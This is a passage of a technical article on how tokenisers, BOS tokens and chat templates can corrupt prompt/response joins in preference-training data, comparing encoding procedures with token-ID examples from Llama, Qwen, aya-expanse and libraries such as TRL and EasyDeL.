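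The added space also changes how punctuation is tokenized. Llama-2's chat format opens a user's turn with `[INST]`, and *Tokenization Gotchas* compares two ways of encoding this after the BOS token. Encoding the two separately gives 1, 518, 25580, 29962, while encoding the joined string gives 1, 29961, 25580, 29962. Both 518 and 29961 stand for the opening bracket, but 518 includes the added space. The first list came from Axolotl, a fine-tuning framework that joins lists of tokens because its mask also works on tokens. The second came from Hugging Face's chat template, which joins strings. If the chosen and rejected sequences both contain 518, the comparison between them is still fair, but a server that sends 29961 gives the model a slightly different prompt from the one it trained on.

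The space that Llama-2's tokeniser adds can reverse the usual advice about the join. If the software encodes "The sky is" and "blue." separately, the tokeniser adds a space before "blue.", so the combined list reads "The sky is blue." even though neither string has a space at the join. If the response already begins with a space, the list contains two. The tokeniser also adds a space to a response that follows a newline, where none belongs.

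AI21's *Special tokens and whitespaces* describes a tokeniser that adds a space at the start of each line, not just at the start of the text. A response that follows a newline should get this space whether it is encoded jointly with the prompt or separately, but a response that continues a line gets it only when encoded separately. Version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library makes such settings visible in the tokeniser's definition, and Llama's definition shows that its tokeniser may add a space before the text. A quicker way to check whether a tokeniser adds a space is to encode a single word and print the tokens.

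### Newlines and punctuation

Newlines merge more readily than spaces, both with each other and with punctuation. GPT-4's splitting rule puts a run of newlines in one chunk, and puts a run of punctuation in the same chunk as any newlines that follow it, so a full stop and a newline can become one token, as can a colon and two newlines. If the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the response begins with a newline, the colon and the newline share a chunk and can merge into a token that crosses the join.

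Chat prompts often end with a newline. In the Phi-3 example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the rendered prompt ends with the assistant-turn marker and a newline, and the response starts with "It is blue." If the response also started with a newline, the two newlines would be adjacent, and many tokenisers have a single token for the pair.

GPT-2, by contrast, encodes two newlines at the end of a text as one token but splits them into two when a word follows directly, because its rule separates the last whitespace character of a run from the rest when other text follows. If a space comes before the word, that space is the last character, so the newlines stay together. When a prompt ends in two newlines, the responses "Blue." and " Green." therefore produce different prompt tokens, although neither response contains a newline.

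A newline can also disappear. *Tokenization Gotchas* gives an example from a chat model called Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, in which the text "Ok" and a newline come before the special token that opens a turn:

| Method | Token IDs |
|---|---|
| Encode "Ok" with its newline, then the special token, and join the lists | 6504, 13, 32001 |
| Encode the joined string | 6504, 32001 |

Token 13, the newline, is missing from the second list, probably because some special tokens strip the whitespace next to them. In llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, *Per token attributes (#7685)* added two attributes for this behaviour. "lstrip" strips whitespace on the left of a token, and "rstrip" strips it on the right. The developers tested "rstrip" with Phi-3 and "lstrip" with Jina v2.

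If Phi-3's marker for the assistant's turn has the "rstrip" attribute, joint encoding removes every newline and space between the marker and the first visible character of the response. Separate encoding would keep a newline at the start of the response, because the tokeniser receives the response without the marker. If only one response in a preference pair starts with a newline, joint encoding would therefore remove a difference in the opening tokens that separate encoding preserves.

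The same errors can occur at the end of a response. If one response ends with a full stop and the other with a full stop and a newline, their last tokens can differ. A newline just before an end-of-turn token may also disappear, as it did after "Ok". Both problems affect the score and can also change the divisor in losses that average over tokens, but neither changes the prompt tokens.

Under GPT-4's rule, punctuation can also merge with the word after it, as in ".get". A prompt that ends with an opening quotation mark or bracket is therefore unsafe if the response starts with a letter. A prompt that ends with a dollar sign is safe before "100", since the rule separates digits from symbols, but not before "USD". Llama 3 groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1234 into "123" and "4", and a join after the 2 is unsafe. Qwen's rule gives each digit its own chunk, so a join between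 any two digits is safe.

### Text without reliable spaces

The cut before each space protects most English joins, but not text whose words run together. Xu and colleagues measured how often boundaries between words, or the ends of punctuation marks in code, fell inside a token. They used 1,000 Wikipedia entries each for Chinese and German, and 200 snippets for each of six programming languages. Software identified the words in Chinese and the parts of compound words in German. The table gives the percentages for seven tokenisers, with Python as the example of code.

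| Tokeniser | Chinese | German | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 14.1 | 3.4 | 25.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 68.1 |
| Mistral NeMo | 18.1 | 5.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.4 | 4.4 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3 | 24.5 | 37.8 | 68.1 |
| Hunyuan | 24.9 | 37.2 | 66.3 |

Most responses in preference pairs begin at the start of a message or sentence, not at a random word boundary, so these figures don't measure how often preference pairs break. They are more relevant to datasets in which the response completes an unfinished line.

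In Chinese, 是一个 ("is a") is one token in some vocabularies, so a prompt that ends after 是 ("is") stops in the middle of that token. A larger Chinese vocabulary does not clearly prevent this. Hunyuan has about ten times as many Chinese tokens as Llama 3, but the problem occurs at almost the same rate with both. Liu and colleagues note that the tokenisers of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 have Chinese tokens that span several words or whole sentences.

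Ending a Chinese prompt with a full stop may not help either. GPT-4's rule counts Chinese characters as letters, and Chinese has no space after a full stop, so the full stop and the next sentence can fall into one chunk. DeepSeek-V3's rule puts runs of Chinese characters in their own chunks, so cutting after a full stop is safe. Adding a newline after the full stop makes the cut safe under both rules, provided the response doesn't begin with another newline.

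German puts spaces between words, but it also has long compounds. *Eigelb*, "egg yolk", consists of *Ei* and *gelb*, but Xu and colleagues give its tokens as " E", "igel" and "b", so a prompt that ends with " Ei" ends inside the token "igel". The risk depends heavily on the tokeniser, with a rate of 3.4 per cent for Gemma and 37.8 per cent for Llama 3. Cutting the text at a space avoids the problem.

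Code has the highest rates because its punctuation comes in clusters. In the Python line "def main():", the last three characters form one token. A prompt that ends with "def main()" splits that token, even though it looks complete to a programmer. Cutting after the colon can also be unsafe, because the newline that follows may merge into the same token. Under GPT-4's rule, the safe place to cut is after that newline, leaving the next line's indentation to the response.

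SuperBPE, the tokeniser that Liu and colleagues built to merge across spaces, can make the join unsafe even in ordinary English. If a common phrase starts in the prompt and ends in the response, one token may cover both parts, however carefully the dataset places its spaces. In their main experiments, the vocabulary has 200,000 entries, and the best model's tokeniser kept the whitespace rule for the first 180,000 and dropped it for the rest. Their example sentence, "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way.", takes 13 tokens with ordinary BPE and 7 with SuperBPE.

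### When only one response breaks

Many of these faults affect both responses alike, but it is more harmful when only one response begins with a space or newline. Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* has such a pair in its example for a function that splits preference pairs into single rows. The prompt is "The sun is", the chosen response is "in the sky." and the rejected response is " in the sea." Only the rejected response begins with a space, so the chosen text becomes "The sun isin the sky." The pre-tokeniser treats " isin" as one word, and merges can reach across the join. This is only a documentation example, but it shows how easy the error is to miss.

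Different sources make the error likely. Annotators who type into a web form seldom start with a space, while a model that continues raw text usually does. A program that stores one model's output may strip whitespace, and another may keep it. Consider the prompt "Answer:" with the chosen response " Blue." and a rejected response from another source, under GPT-4's splitting rule:

| Start of the rejected response | Chunks after "Answer" | Effect on the prompt |
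|---|---|---|
| space, then "Green." | ":", " Green", "." | none |
| "Green." | ":Green", "." | the colon can merge with the word |
| newline, then "Green." | ":" with the newline, "Green", "." | the colon's token now includes the newline |

In the last row, the colon and the newline share one token, so a mask that skips as many tokens as the prompt has on its own also skips the newline. The model then predicts "Green" after one colon token and " Blue" after a different one. If most rejected responses come from the same source, the colon's token indicates the label before the response begins.

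Cleaning scripts can fix or introduce whitespace errors at the join. Stripping both responses and then adding one space before each makes the pair consistent. Stripping alone turns " blue." into "blue.", so the full text becomes "The sky isblue." Stripping only one of the two response columns introduces the error in that column alone. Stripping can also change the content of code, because indentation is part of a Python program.

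Chat templates may strip whitespace too. If a template trims every message, a stray newline at the start of one response disappears before tokenisation, but the join is no longer where the original strings would put it. To handle this, EasyDeL, a training library with code copied from Hugging Face, renders the prompt alone and then with each response. It takes everything after the length of the rendered prompt as the response, and stops with an error if the combined text doesn't begin with the rendered prompt. This check catches a template that renders the prompt differently once a response follows, but misses a space at the start of only one response if the template leaves it in place.

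Another weakness of pairs without a separate prompt is that the software must work out where the prompt ends. EasyDeL's code compares the two texts character by character, cuts at the first difference, and moves the cut back by one if the character before it is a space. For "The sky is blue." and "The sky is green." this gives the prompt "The sky is" and two responses with leading spaces. For "The sky is blue." and "The sky is black." the cut falls inside a word, giving the prompt "The sky is bl" and the responses "ue." and "ack."

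The code also goes wrong when one text is the beginning of the other, because it finds no difference and cuts before the last shared character. For example, it splits "The sky is blue" and "The sky is blue today" into the prompt "The sky is blu" and the responses "e" and "e today". Storing the prompt in its own field, as Hugging Face recommends, avoids both errors.

### Where to cut in each type of text

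The rules below assume that both responses follow the same convention and that the tokeniser adds no space of its own.

| Type of text | Where to cut | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| English and similar languages | After the last word or closing punctuation mark, with the space on the response | Tokenisers with multi-word tokens; Llama-2's tokeniser under separate encoding, which supplies the space itself |
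| Numbers | Before the space in front of the number, never inside the number | Tokenisers that give every digit its own token allow a cut between digits |
| Chat messages | After everything the template puts before the response, which starts with a visible character | Responses whose opening whitespace has meaning, such as indented code |
| Text that continues on a new line | After the newline, with no further newline at the start of the response | GPT-2 splits two newlines before a word, so one is safer |
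| Chinese and Japanese | After a newline or a special token | Tokenisers that separate punctuation from the characters after it also allow a cut after a full stop |
| German and other languages with long compounds | At a space, never inside a compound | As for English |
| Code | After the newline at the end of a line, with the indentation on the response | GPT-2's rule can group the newline with the indentation |
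| Any text under a multi-word tokeniser | At a special token | Ordinary spaces offer no protection, so each pair needs a check |

Some tasks require an unsafe cut between prompt and response. A code-completion dataset may need prompts that stop after "def main()" because programmers pause there, and moving the colon into the prompt would remove it from what the model should learn to write. The cut then has to stay where it is, and the encoding method determines which tokens the loss compares.

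## Adding the start token and chat template exactly once

Even when the spacing between the prompt and response is correct, software can add unwanted tokens to a preference pair. The tokeniser, the chat template, the training library and the inference server can each add a BOS token, although the model expects only one. Software can also apply the chat template twice, which can duplicate role markers, the system message or even the user's question.

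### Where a second BOS token comes from

A duplicated BOS token usually comes from rendering a conversation as a string that already includes the token, then encoding that string with the tokeniser's default settings. *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know* (2025) shows this with aya-expanse-8b, a Cohere model whose BOS token has the ID 5.

| Settings for encoding the rendered text | Token IDs |
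|---|---|
| Default | 5, 5, 255000, 255006, 11214, …, 255007, 82653, 21, 255001 |
| `add_special_tokens=False` | 5, 255000, 255006, 11214, …, 255007, 82653, 21, 255001 |

Llama 3.1, whose BOS token is 128000, behaves the same way. In the discussion *two BOS token id is right?*, opened by hpsun, rendering and encoding the conversation in a single call gives a sequence starting with 128000, 128006, 9125. Rendering in one call and encoding in another duplicates the BOS token, so the sequence starts with 128000, 128000, 128006, 9125.

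Training libraries can make the second call without the user noticing. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, irvingjr found two start tokens after rendering a conversation and encoding it with special tokens enabled, and noted that Hugging Face's supervised fine-tuning trainer also enables them. EasyDeL's DPO trainer has an option that adds a start token before the prompt, which duplicates the token if the prompt's template already added one.

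vLLM, a popular inference server, has had the same bug. Its chat function turned the conversation into a string and passed it to a function that encoded it again. nike00811 (2025), in *[Bugfix] llm.chat bos token duplicate*, printed the resulting Llama 3.1 prompt, which began with two BOS tokens (128000, 128000). Even if the training data is correct, a model trained with one BOS token may then receive two in use. The bug can also affect the training data if developers use the server to generate the responses.

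Llama.cpp leaves both BOS tokens in place but prints a warning. JohannesGaessler, who added the warning in May 2024, wrote that two BOS tokens are almost always a user error. The user in *about bos token* got the warning after passing plain messages to a Llama 3 model, without typing a BOS token.

The simplest remedy is to stop the tokeniser from adding special tokens when it encodes text that a template has already rendered. Users have also suggested removing the BOS token from the template or changing the tokeniser's default, but both can leave other inputs without a BOS token. Calls that render and encode in one step rely on the template to add it, while plain text relies on the tokeniser.

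### Models that do not use a BOS token

For some models, sequences should not start with a BOS token, even if the vocabulary includes one. Qwen2.5-0.5B does not define a BOS token. Phi-3-mini defines one (ID 1), but neither its tokeniser nor its chat template adds it in the examples in *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know*.

Omitting the start token (BOS) can also be a mistake. In *Tokenizer needs to be fixed for BOS handling*, dzhulgakov reported that the tokeniser in a Llama release did not add it to plain text. Switching off special tokens everywhere causes the same problem in preference data without a chat template, because nothing else adds the start token. The tokeniser should then add it when encoding the prompt but not when encoding the responses.

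Whether the input should begin with a BOS token depends on how the model was trained. ZhaofengWu, in *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*, noticed that the chat template of LLaMA3-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, produced no BOS token, although the template of Meta's Llama 3 Instruct did. The maintainers replied that Meta had corrected its tokeniser after their project and that they had trained the model without the token. They also remove it when running their reward model, which scores responses. Adding a BOS token to the template would give LLaMA3-SFT an input it did not see during fine-tuning.

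### Three BOS faults in a preference pair

A wrong BOS token affects the comparison differently depending on its position. In the aya-expanse example, the prompt starts with tokens 5 and 255000 and ends with 255007, the marker for the assistant's role. The table assumes that the software uses the same count of prompt tokens for both masks. That count leaves out any duplicate BOS token, except in the second row, where the duplicate is included.

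| Sequence | Chosen starts with | Rejected starts with | First scored token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS once | 5, 255000 | 5, 255000 | The first token of each response |
| BOS doubled in both prompts | 5, 5, 255000 | 5, 5, 255000 | The first token of each response |
| BOS before each response | 5, 255000 | 5, 255000 | 5 in both |
| BOS doubled in the chosen sequence only | 5, 5, 255000 | 5, 255000 | 255007 in the chosen sequence, the response's first token in the rejected one |

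If both prompts in a pair start with two BOS tokens, the comparison is still fair because the prompts are identical, scoring starts at the same character, and the reference model also receives the duplicate. The only drawback is that the model trains on a slightly unusual prompt format, which may differ from the one it receives in use.

A BOS token before each response usually comes from encoding the prompt and response separately with special tokens left on. Aya-expanse's tokeniser encodes "Beautiful is better than ugly" as 5, 82653 and so on, where 5 is the BOS token. Encoding a response this way puts a BOS token at the join, inside the scored region. Both responses have the same token after the same prompt, so its log-probability and gradient cancel in the DPO loss. But the model predicts every later token, and learns to prefer one response over the other, with a start token in the middle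 of the context. In use, the prompt ends without that token.

In a loss that averages over tokens, such as SimPO's, the stray BOS token's contribution does not cancel if the responses differ in length. ORPO's fine-tuning term also trains the model to start its answers with one.

A duplicated start token harms the comparison most when it appears in only one of the two sequences. The sequences then differ from the second token on, so the two responses follow different prompt tokens. The duplicate also shifts every later token in its sequence one place to the right, so a mask that skips a fixed number of tokens starts scoring one token early there. A rule that starts scoring after the shared prefix does worse, because that prefix is now a single token and nearly the entire prompt is scored.

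For this to happen, the two responses must be prepared differently. A developer might combine chosen responses that were already rendered with rejected ones that were not, or run a script that removes duplicate BOS tokens from only one column. Either would affect every pair in the same way, so the model could identify the chosen response from the number of BOS tokens.

### Why a template cannot render a response alone

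Chat templates are designed for whole conversations, and many add opening tokens before the first message, even if that message is a response. Rendering the prompt and the response separately can therefore duplicate those tokens. *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know* warns against ever applying a template to a response alone.

The article's token lists show roughly how much text this can add. Llama 3.2's template opens the conversation with a BOS token and a 25-token system message, including its markers, although the example contains no system message. If the template treated the answer "Beautiful." the same way, the rendered response would have 33 tokens: one for the BOS token, 25 for the system message, four for the assistant's header, and three for the answer and its end marker. The template of DBRX, a Databricks model, inserts a system message of more than 200 tokens.

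Some published recipes render the response alone anyway. A user who asked *What is the correct way to parse data for DPO?* had found two conflicting code examples. One applied the template separately to the prompt, the last chosen message and the last rejected message. The other rendered each whole conversation and provided no separate prompt.

The first recipe can work if the template outputs only role markers and messages. The Zephyr conversation in Hugging Face's *Chat templates* has no extra opening text, so its separately rendered pieces should join into the correct text. The assistant's header would be part of both responses, but it is identical and cancels in DPO. With Llama 3.2's template, the same code would put a second BOS token and a second system message between the question and the answer. The second recipe renders the text correctly but doesn't mark where the prompt ends, so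 the trainer has to infer it.

Combining the two recipes repeats the user's question. In *Possible bug that decreases the performance*, davidpeer found that an ORPO tutorial applied the template to the full chosen conversation and stored the result as the response, and the trainer then put the prompt in front of it. The scored region therefore began with the user's question, so ORPO's fine-tuning term trained the model to repeat the question before answering it. davidpeer noticed the bug because the trained model sometimes failed to stop. This evidence is anecdotal, and davidpeer did not isolate the repeated question as the cause.

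### Rendering a pair correctly

The safe method lets the template see the whole conversation and finds the response by subtraction:

1. Render the prompt messages as text, with the generation marker at the end. This is the text that opens the assistant's turn, and Hugging Face's option for it is `add_generation_prompt=True`.
2. Render the prompt messages and the chosen response together as text, without the generation marker.
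3. Check that the second text begins with the whole of the first. If it doesn't, stop.
4. Take the remainder of the second text as the response.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the rejected response, using the same rendered prompt.
6. Encode the results without adding special tokens.

In the aya-expanse example, the first text corresponds to the token sequence that starts with 5 and ends with 255007. The second adds 82653, 21 and 255001, which are the word "Beautiful", the full stop and the end-of-turn marker. The BOS token appears once, in the prompt, and the added tokens include no header. Whether to encode the two parts separately or together is a further decision.

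Hugging Face's guide recommends setting `add_generation_prompt` to false for training. That is right for the full conversation, which already contains the assistant's header, but the prompt needs the header added, or it would count as part of the response. The guide also says that the option has no effect for models like Llama. This is true of Llama 2's format but not of Llama 3.1's, and the prompt in hpsun's discussion ends with the tokens 128006, 78191, 128007 and 271, which are the assistant's header followed by two newlines.

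If the prompt's last message is from the assistant, such as the first half of an answer, the generation marker would wrongly open a new turn. In that case, Hugging Face's own function continues the final message with the `continue_final_message` option, which removes the end-of-turn token so that the response can follow directly.

Templates may also insert the date. Hpsun's prompt contains "Today Date: 26 Jul 2024", and the Llama 3.2 list in the tokeniser article includes the token IDs for 18 April 2025, the day the article appeared. Rendering the chosen column on one day and the rejected column on the next could give the two sequences different prompts. Setting the date explicitly prevents this, and rendering both columns in the same run almost always does too.

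The remainder should include whatever the model must produce to end its turn. Encoding the response text alone usually leaves this out, because most tokenisers don't add an end token automatically. Llama 3.2's template finishes with the end-of-turn token, but Qwen2.5's adds a newline after it. The model never has to produce that newline in use, because generation stops at the end-of-turn token, but it will be scored in training unless the software removes it. If a tokeniser uses the same ID for padding and for the end of a turn, a mask that excludes every padding ID also excludes the real end tokens from the score.

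Developers can leave much of this to the trainer. Hugging Face's DPO trainer applies the chat template if the dataset contains lists of messages. It can't do so for text that the developer has already rendered, so mixing message lists with rendered text makes duplicates more likely.

### Templates that fail the check

The check in step 3 assumes that a template renders the earlier part of a conversation the same way whatever comes after it. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* calls such a template prefix-preserving and provides a function that tests for this. The Qwen3 template is not prefix-preserving, because it puts an empty reasoning block before an assistant message that ends the conversation but omits the block once a tool result follows. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that the template searches backwards from the end for the latest real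 user message and uses its position to determine which reasoning to keep.

A prompt with several turns can therefore change when the template renders it with a response, which makes the check fail. Hugging Face supplies corrected training templates for more than a dozen model families, including Llama 3, Gemma, Phi-3 and several versions of Qwen. In its example of the corrected Qwen3 template, the answer "It is blue." keeps its empty reasoning block after the user asks another question.

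That block may end up in the response, because the ordinary generation marker stops before it. If both responses have an empty block, it cancels in DPO. If only one has it, the model also learns a preference about the reasoning format, and the check will not detect this.

*Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models* reports the opposite arrangement in DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, whose template puts the opening reasoning tag in the prompt. A reward function that looked for the tag only in the response was unlikely to find it. In a preference pair, the check fails if the template writes the tag for the generation marker but not when it renders a finished answer. If both the generation marker and the stored response contain the tag, joining them duplicates it.

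### How much a wrong BOS token matters

Hugging Face warns that duplicated special tokens hurt a model's performance, but gives no measurements. User reports are mixed. One developer ran Llama 3.1 in two programs with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and got different texts. The first program had added the BOS token twice. When the developer added a second BOS token in the other program, it produced the same text as the first, so the duplicate caused the difference.

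This anecdote shows that the duplicate can change the output, but not that it makes the output worse. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change can make greedy decoding pick the other one and produce a different sentence. The extra token's effect on attention is a more likely explanation than the shift in position, which the developer blamed. Llama's position encoding depends on the distance between tokens, and moving all later tokens by one place leaves their distances unchanged.

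In hpsun's discussion, another user wrote that performance hadn't noticeably changed, although the loss mask had become harder to customise. It's not entirely clear whether the user meant the effect of the duplicate token or of removing the BOS token from the template. The maintainers of LLaMA3-SFT said the BOS token changed their reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Both reports are also anecdotal, since neither came with a description of the test.

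Actual measurements come from Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, who repeated the BOS token up to eight times before 1,024 web texts of at most 64 tokens. They measured the average loss per token, in nats, on the text that followed:

| Model | BOS once | BOS twice | BOS eight times | No BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.66 | 2.68 | 2.93 | 2.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.22 | 3.27 | 3.92 | 3.32 |

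One duplicate BOS token raised the loss by 0.02 or 0.05, less than omitting the token did. Mistral-7B, by contrast, did slightly better without the token, with a loss of 2.39 instead of 2.44. These are ordinary prediction losses for models without chat training, so they don't measure the effect on a preference run. As a rough guide, a difference of 0.02 in only one response's average log-probability would change the expression inside SimPO's sigmoid by 0.04 at $\beta = 2$. Omitting the BOS token from only one sequence would change it by 0.26, based on the figures for Llama-3.1-8B.

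The size of the effect depends on how the model uses its first token. Attention heads pass information between tokens, and each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the current token and those before it, even when it has nothing useful to contribute. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the first token receives the weight in such cases, which makes it what researchers call an attention sink. In one Gemma 7B head they examined, the BOS token passed very little information to the other tokens, so attending to it left them almost unchanged. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt went to the BOS token.

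Barbero and colleagues also trained small models of about 120 million parameters with different rules for the BOS token. When BOS had always come first in training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which makes the correct next token about 130 times less probable on average. When BOS had not always come first, removing it changed the loss by only about 0.01, because the models used whatever token came first. These results are a strong reason to follow the model's training convention. A weaker sink is not harmful in itself, though, since *BOS Summary* (2026) replaced the usual BOS representation with one based on the input, which moved attention from the BOS token to the prompt's content and improved performance.

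*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi et al., 2026) suggests why a duplicate BOS token at the start does so little damage. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output contains no information from other tokens, and the paper reports that this helps make it a sink. A second BOS token can attend only to itself and an identical token, so it is in nearly the same state. In the paper's experiments with other repeated tokens, the copies before the first different token behaved like the first token in three of five models. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other two.

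A BOS token in the middle of a sequence can become an attention sink, a position that draws a large share of the model's attention. Kiya and colleagues swapped the BOS token with the token in sixteenth place and counted the attention heads that gave that place an average weight above 0.3. Almost no heads did so when an ordinary token was there. With the BOS token there, 43 per cent of heads did in Llama-3.2-3B, 64 per cent in Mistral-7B and 76 per cent in Llama-2-7B. A BOS token between the prompt and the response would probably become a sink too, right before the tokens used to compute the loss.

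A BOS token at the join may also signal that a new text has begun. *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024) describes translation models trained on many sentence pairs in a row, with an end token between them. The models had to learn to ignore everything before that token, and came to treat it as the start of a translation. Without it, the smallest model's score on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations, fell from 41.1 to 30.8. If a chat model has learned to treat BOS tokens in the same way, one at the join would make it more likely to ignore the prompt.

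## Choosing how to encode the pair

If no merge crosses the boundary between prompt and response, encoding them separately normally gives the same tokens as encoding them together. The choice matters for pairs that have to be split where a merge can cross the boundary, and for pairs that nobody has checked.

The prompt "The answer is ", with the chosen response "42" and the rejected response "forty-two", shows how the procedures differ. Llama 3's tokeniser splits the prompt into four tokens, the last of which is the trailing space. It merges that space with "forty" but not with "42". In the table, " forty" counts as a single token.

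| Procedure | Prompt tokens, chosen and rejected | Scored text, chosen | Scored text, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoding | 4 and 4, identical | "42" | "forty-two" |
| Joint encoding, cut at the prompt's token count | 4 and 4, last one different | "42" | "-two" |
| Joint encoding, cut moved back on a mismatch | 4 and 3 | "42" | " forty-two" |
| Joint encoding, cut at the shared prefix | 3 and 3, identical | " 42" | " forty-two" |

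Only separate encoding and the cut at the shared prefix score both responses from the same character after the same prompt tokens.

### Separate encoding

1. Encode the prompt once.
2. Encode each response alone, without special tokens.
3. Put the same list of prompt IDs in front of both responses.
4. Mask that list and score the rest.

Encoding the prompt once, separately from the responses, gives both sequences the same prompt tokens. The mask is also correct, because the number of prompt tokens is the position of the cut. In EasyDeL's trainer, the `tokenize_row` function encodes the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response in three calls and returns three lists. It never compares them with the joint encoding, so it gives no warning when a merge would have crossed the boundary.

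When EasyDeL shortens long texts, both sequences still get the same prompt, so the comparison remains valid. It keeps the end of a long prompt and the beginning of a long response, which can cut off the BOS token at the start of the prompt.

Separate encoding is weak at the response's first tokens. When "forty" follows a lone space, for example, its token probability is a poor guide to how likely the text is. Llama-2's added space is a different error, because it changes the response's text as well as its tokens. Separate encoding suits data with a safe join. It also suits data with an unsafe join if the model will receive the same kind of prompt in use.

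### Joint encoding with a cut at the prompt's token count

1. Encode the prompt alone and count its tokens.
2. Encode the prompt together with each response.
3. Mask that number of tokens in both sequences and score the rest.

Both sequences are canonical, so their tokens follow one another as they do in the model's training text. This also avoids Llama-2's extra space, because the response is never tokenised alone. But the count is right only if the joint encoding starts with the same tokens as the prompt encoded alone. In the example it doesn't, so the mask hides " forty", which is most of the rejected answer.

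The procedure becomes safe if it also compares the start of each joint encoding with the tokens of the prompt encoded alone, and rejects the pair if either one doesn't match. In pairs that pass, both encodings have the same prompt tokens and are split correctly between prompt and response. This is a good default for datasets where few enough pairs fail that they can be dropped.

Some software searches for the join instead of counting. It encodes a piece of text that always precedes the response, such as a role marker, and looks for those IDs in the full sequence. *Tokenizers might cause a potential failure in TRL's DataCollatorForCompletionOnlyLM*, a forum post, explains that the marker can encode to different tokens in context than it does alone, so the search may find no match. A chat template can also mark the assistant's text, which removes the need to search. However, *multiturn tokenization*,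 an article on the reinforcement learning framework VeRL, reports that very few models' templates supported this.

### Moving the cut back by one token

TRL, Hugging Face's library for post-training, once handled mismatches with a function named `build_tokenized_answer`. The port that Cerebras published preserves its logic:

1. Encode the prompt alone, and the prompt together with the response.
2. Place the cut at the prompt's token count.
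3. If the joint encoding's tokens before the cut differ from the prompt's own, move the cut back by one.
4. Treat the tokens before the cut as the prompt and the tokens after it as the response.

The function's description links to a discussion about EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a program that runs benchmarks on language models. A harness has much the same task as a preference trainer, since it often compares the probabilities of fixed answers to one question. The description also gives the property that the function should ensure:

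$$\mathrm{enc}(p + r) = \mathrm{enc}(p) + \mathrm{enc}(p + r)_{>n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in $\mathrm{enc}(p)$, and the last term is the joint encoding without its first $n$ tokens. This condition is weaker than requiring joint and separate encoding to agree. The joint encoding must begin with the prompt's tokens, but the response may have different tokens than it would if encoded alone. Llama-2's tokeniser can meet the weaker condition even though it adds a space to a response when encoding it alone.

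A merge at the join also violates the weaker condition, and moving the cut doesn't fix that. Moving the cut does include the crossing token in the score, provided the merge replaced only the prompt's last token. But the function handles each response separately, so it moves the cut for the rejected response, "forty-two", but not for the chosen one, "42". The space is then scored as part of the rejected response but not the chosen one.

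Cerebras's port contains two tests that can miss this problem. The first requires the joint encoding to have the same length as the prompt's tokens plus the remainder of the joint encoding. Because of how the code builds those lists, this fails only if the joint encoding is shorter than the prompt's encoding. The second compares the two prompts after any move and stops with an error if they differ in more than one token or if their lengths differ by more than one. The "42" pair passes this test because its prompts have four and three tokens, and the first three match.

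A merge that uses up two prompt tokens can also pass. One example uses the prompt " natural language processin" from Xu and colleagues, with "g is useful" as the chosen response and a full stop as the rejected one. After the move, the chosen prompt ends in the single token " processing", and the rejected prompt ends in the two tokens " process" and "in". The prompts differ in one token and by one in length, both within the limits, even though the "g" has moved from the chosen response into its prompt.

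The code also finds the smaller of the two prompt lengths, which would be three for the "42" pair. Using that length for both sequences would fix the pair, but the code applies it only to a copy of the prompt that never enters the training data.

Unequal prompts can cause more trouble when the software shortens long sequences. By default, Cerebras's code allows 2,048 tokens and cuts a prompt to its last 512 if the prompt and the longer response together exceed that limit. If the longer response has 1,000 tokens and the two prompts have 1,048 and 1,049, the first prompt stays whole and the second is cut to 512. This happens only at unlucky lengths, but the test for unequal prompts runs before the cut, so it cannot detect the problem.

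In a later version, Cerebras replaced the error with a logged warning, so pairs that fail the test now stay in the dataset. That version also strips outer whitespace from the prompt and responses, and it puts a text delimiter before each response so it can find the join after the chat template has rendered the conversation. It removes the delimiter before encoding, so the delimiter can't prevent a merge. New projects have little reason to adopt the one-token rule, but people who inherit a dataset or trainer may still encounter it.

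### What TRL does now

TRL reworked its DPO data processing in version 0.12.0. Its release notes, *Major and breaking changes*, list the change but don't describe how it affected encoding. EasyDeL's `tokenize_row`, which encodes the prompt and responses separately, comes from TRL's later code. A Hugging Face test checks that TRL's function of the same name returns one list for the prompt and one for each response. With a limit of four prompt tokens, the expected prompt is 464, 6766, 318 and an end token, and the expected chosen and rejected responses are 4171 and 4077. In GPT-2's vocabulary, these IDs spell "The sky is", " blue" and " green".

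In the documentation for the 2026 releases, the preprocessing section of Hugging Face's DPO manual states only that the trainer tokenises each input with the model's tokeniser. It doesn't specify whether the prompt and response are encoded together or separately, and it mentions no warning for a mismatch. Hugging Face's manual for ordinary fine-tuning, *SFT Trainer*, specifies that the trainer joins the prompt and response before tokenising them.

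The DPO trainer may not do the same. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) explains that TRL's developers prefer independent trainers with duplicated code to a shared base. The article also announces plans for automatic warnings during training, but its examples concern memory use, rewards and the size of updates. Hugging Face also documents a TRL function that checks whether a chat template preserves the start of a conversation, but this tests the template, not the pairs in a dataset.

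A developer can check how an installed version encodes the pair by passing it the "forty-two" example and printing the prepared tokens. A lone space followed by "forty" means the trainer encodes the prompt and response separately. The single token " forty" means it encodes them together, and the mask then shows which cutting rule it uses.

### Cutting both sequences at the shared prefix

1. Encode the prompt alone, the prompt with the chosen response, and the prompt with the rejected response.
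2. Compare the three lists from the start and find the last position up to which all three agree.
3. Place the cut there in both sequences.

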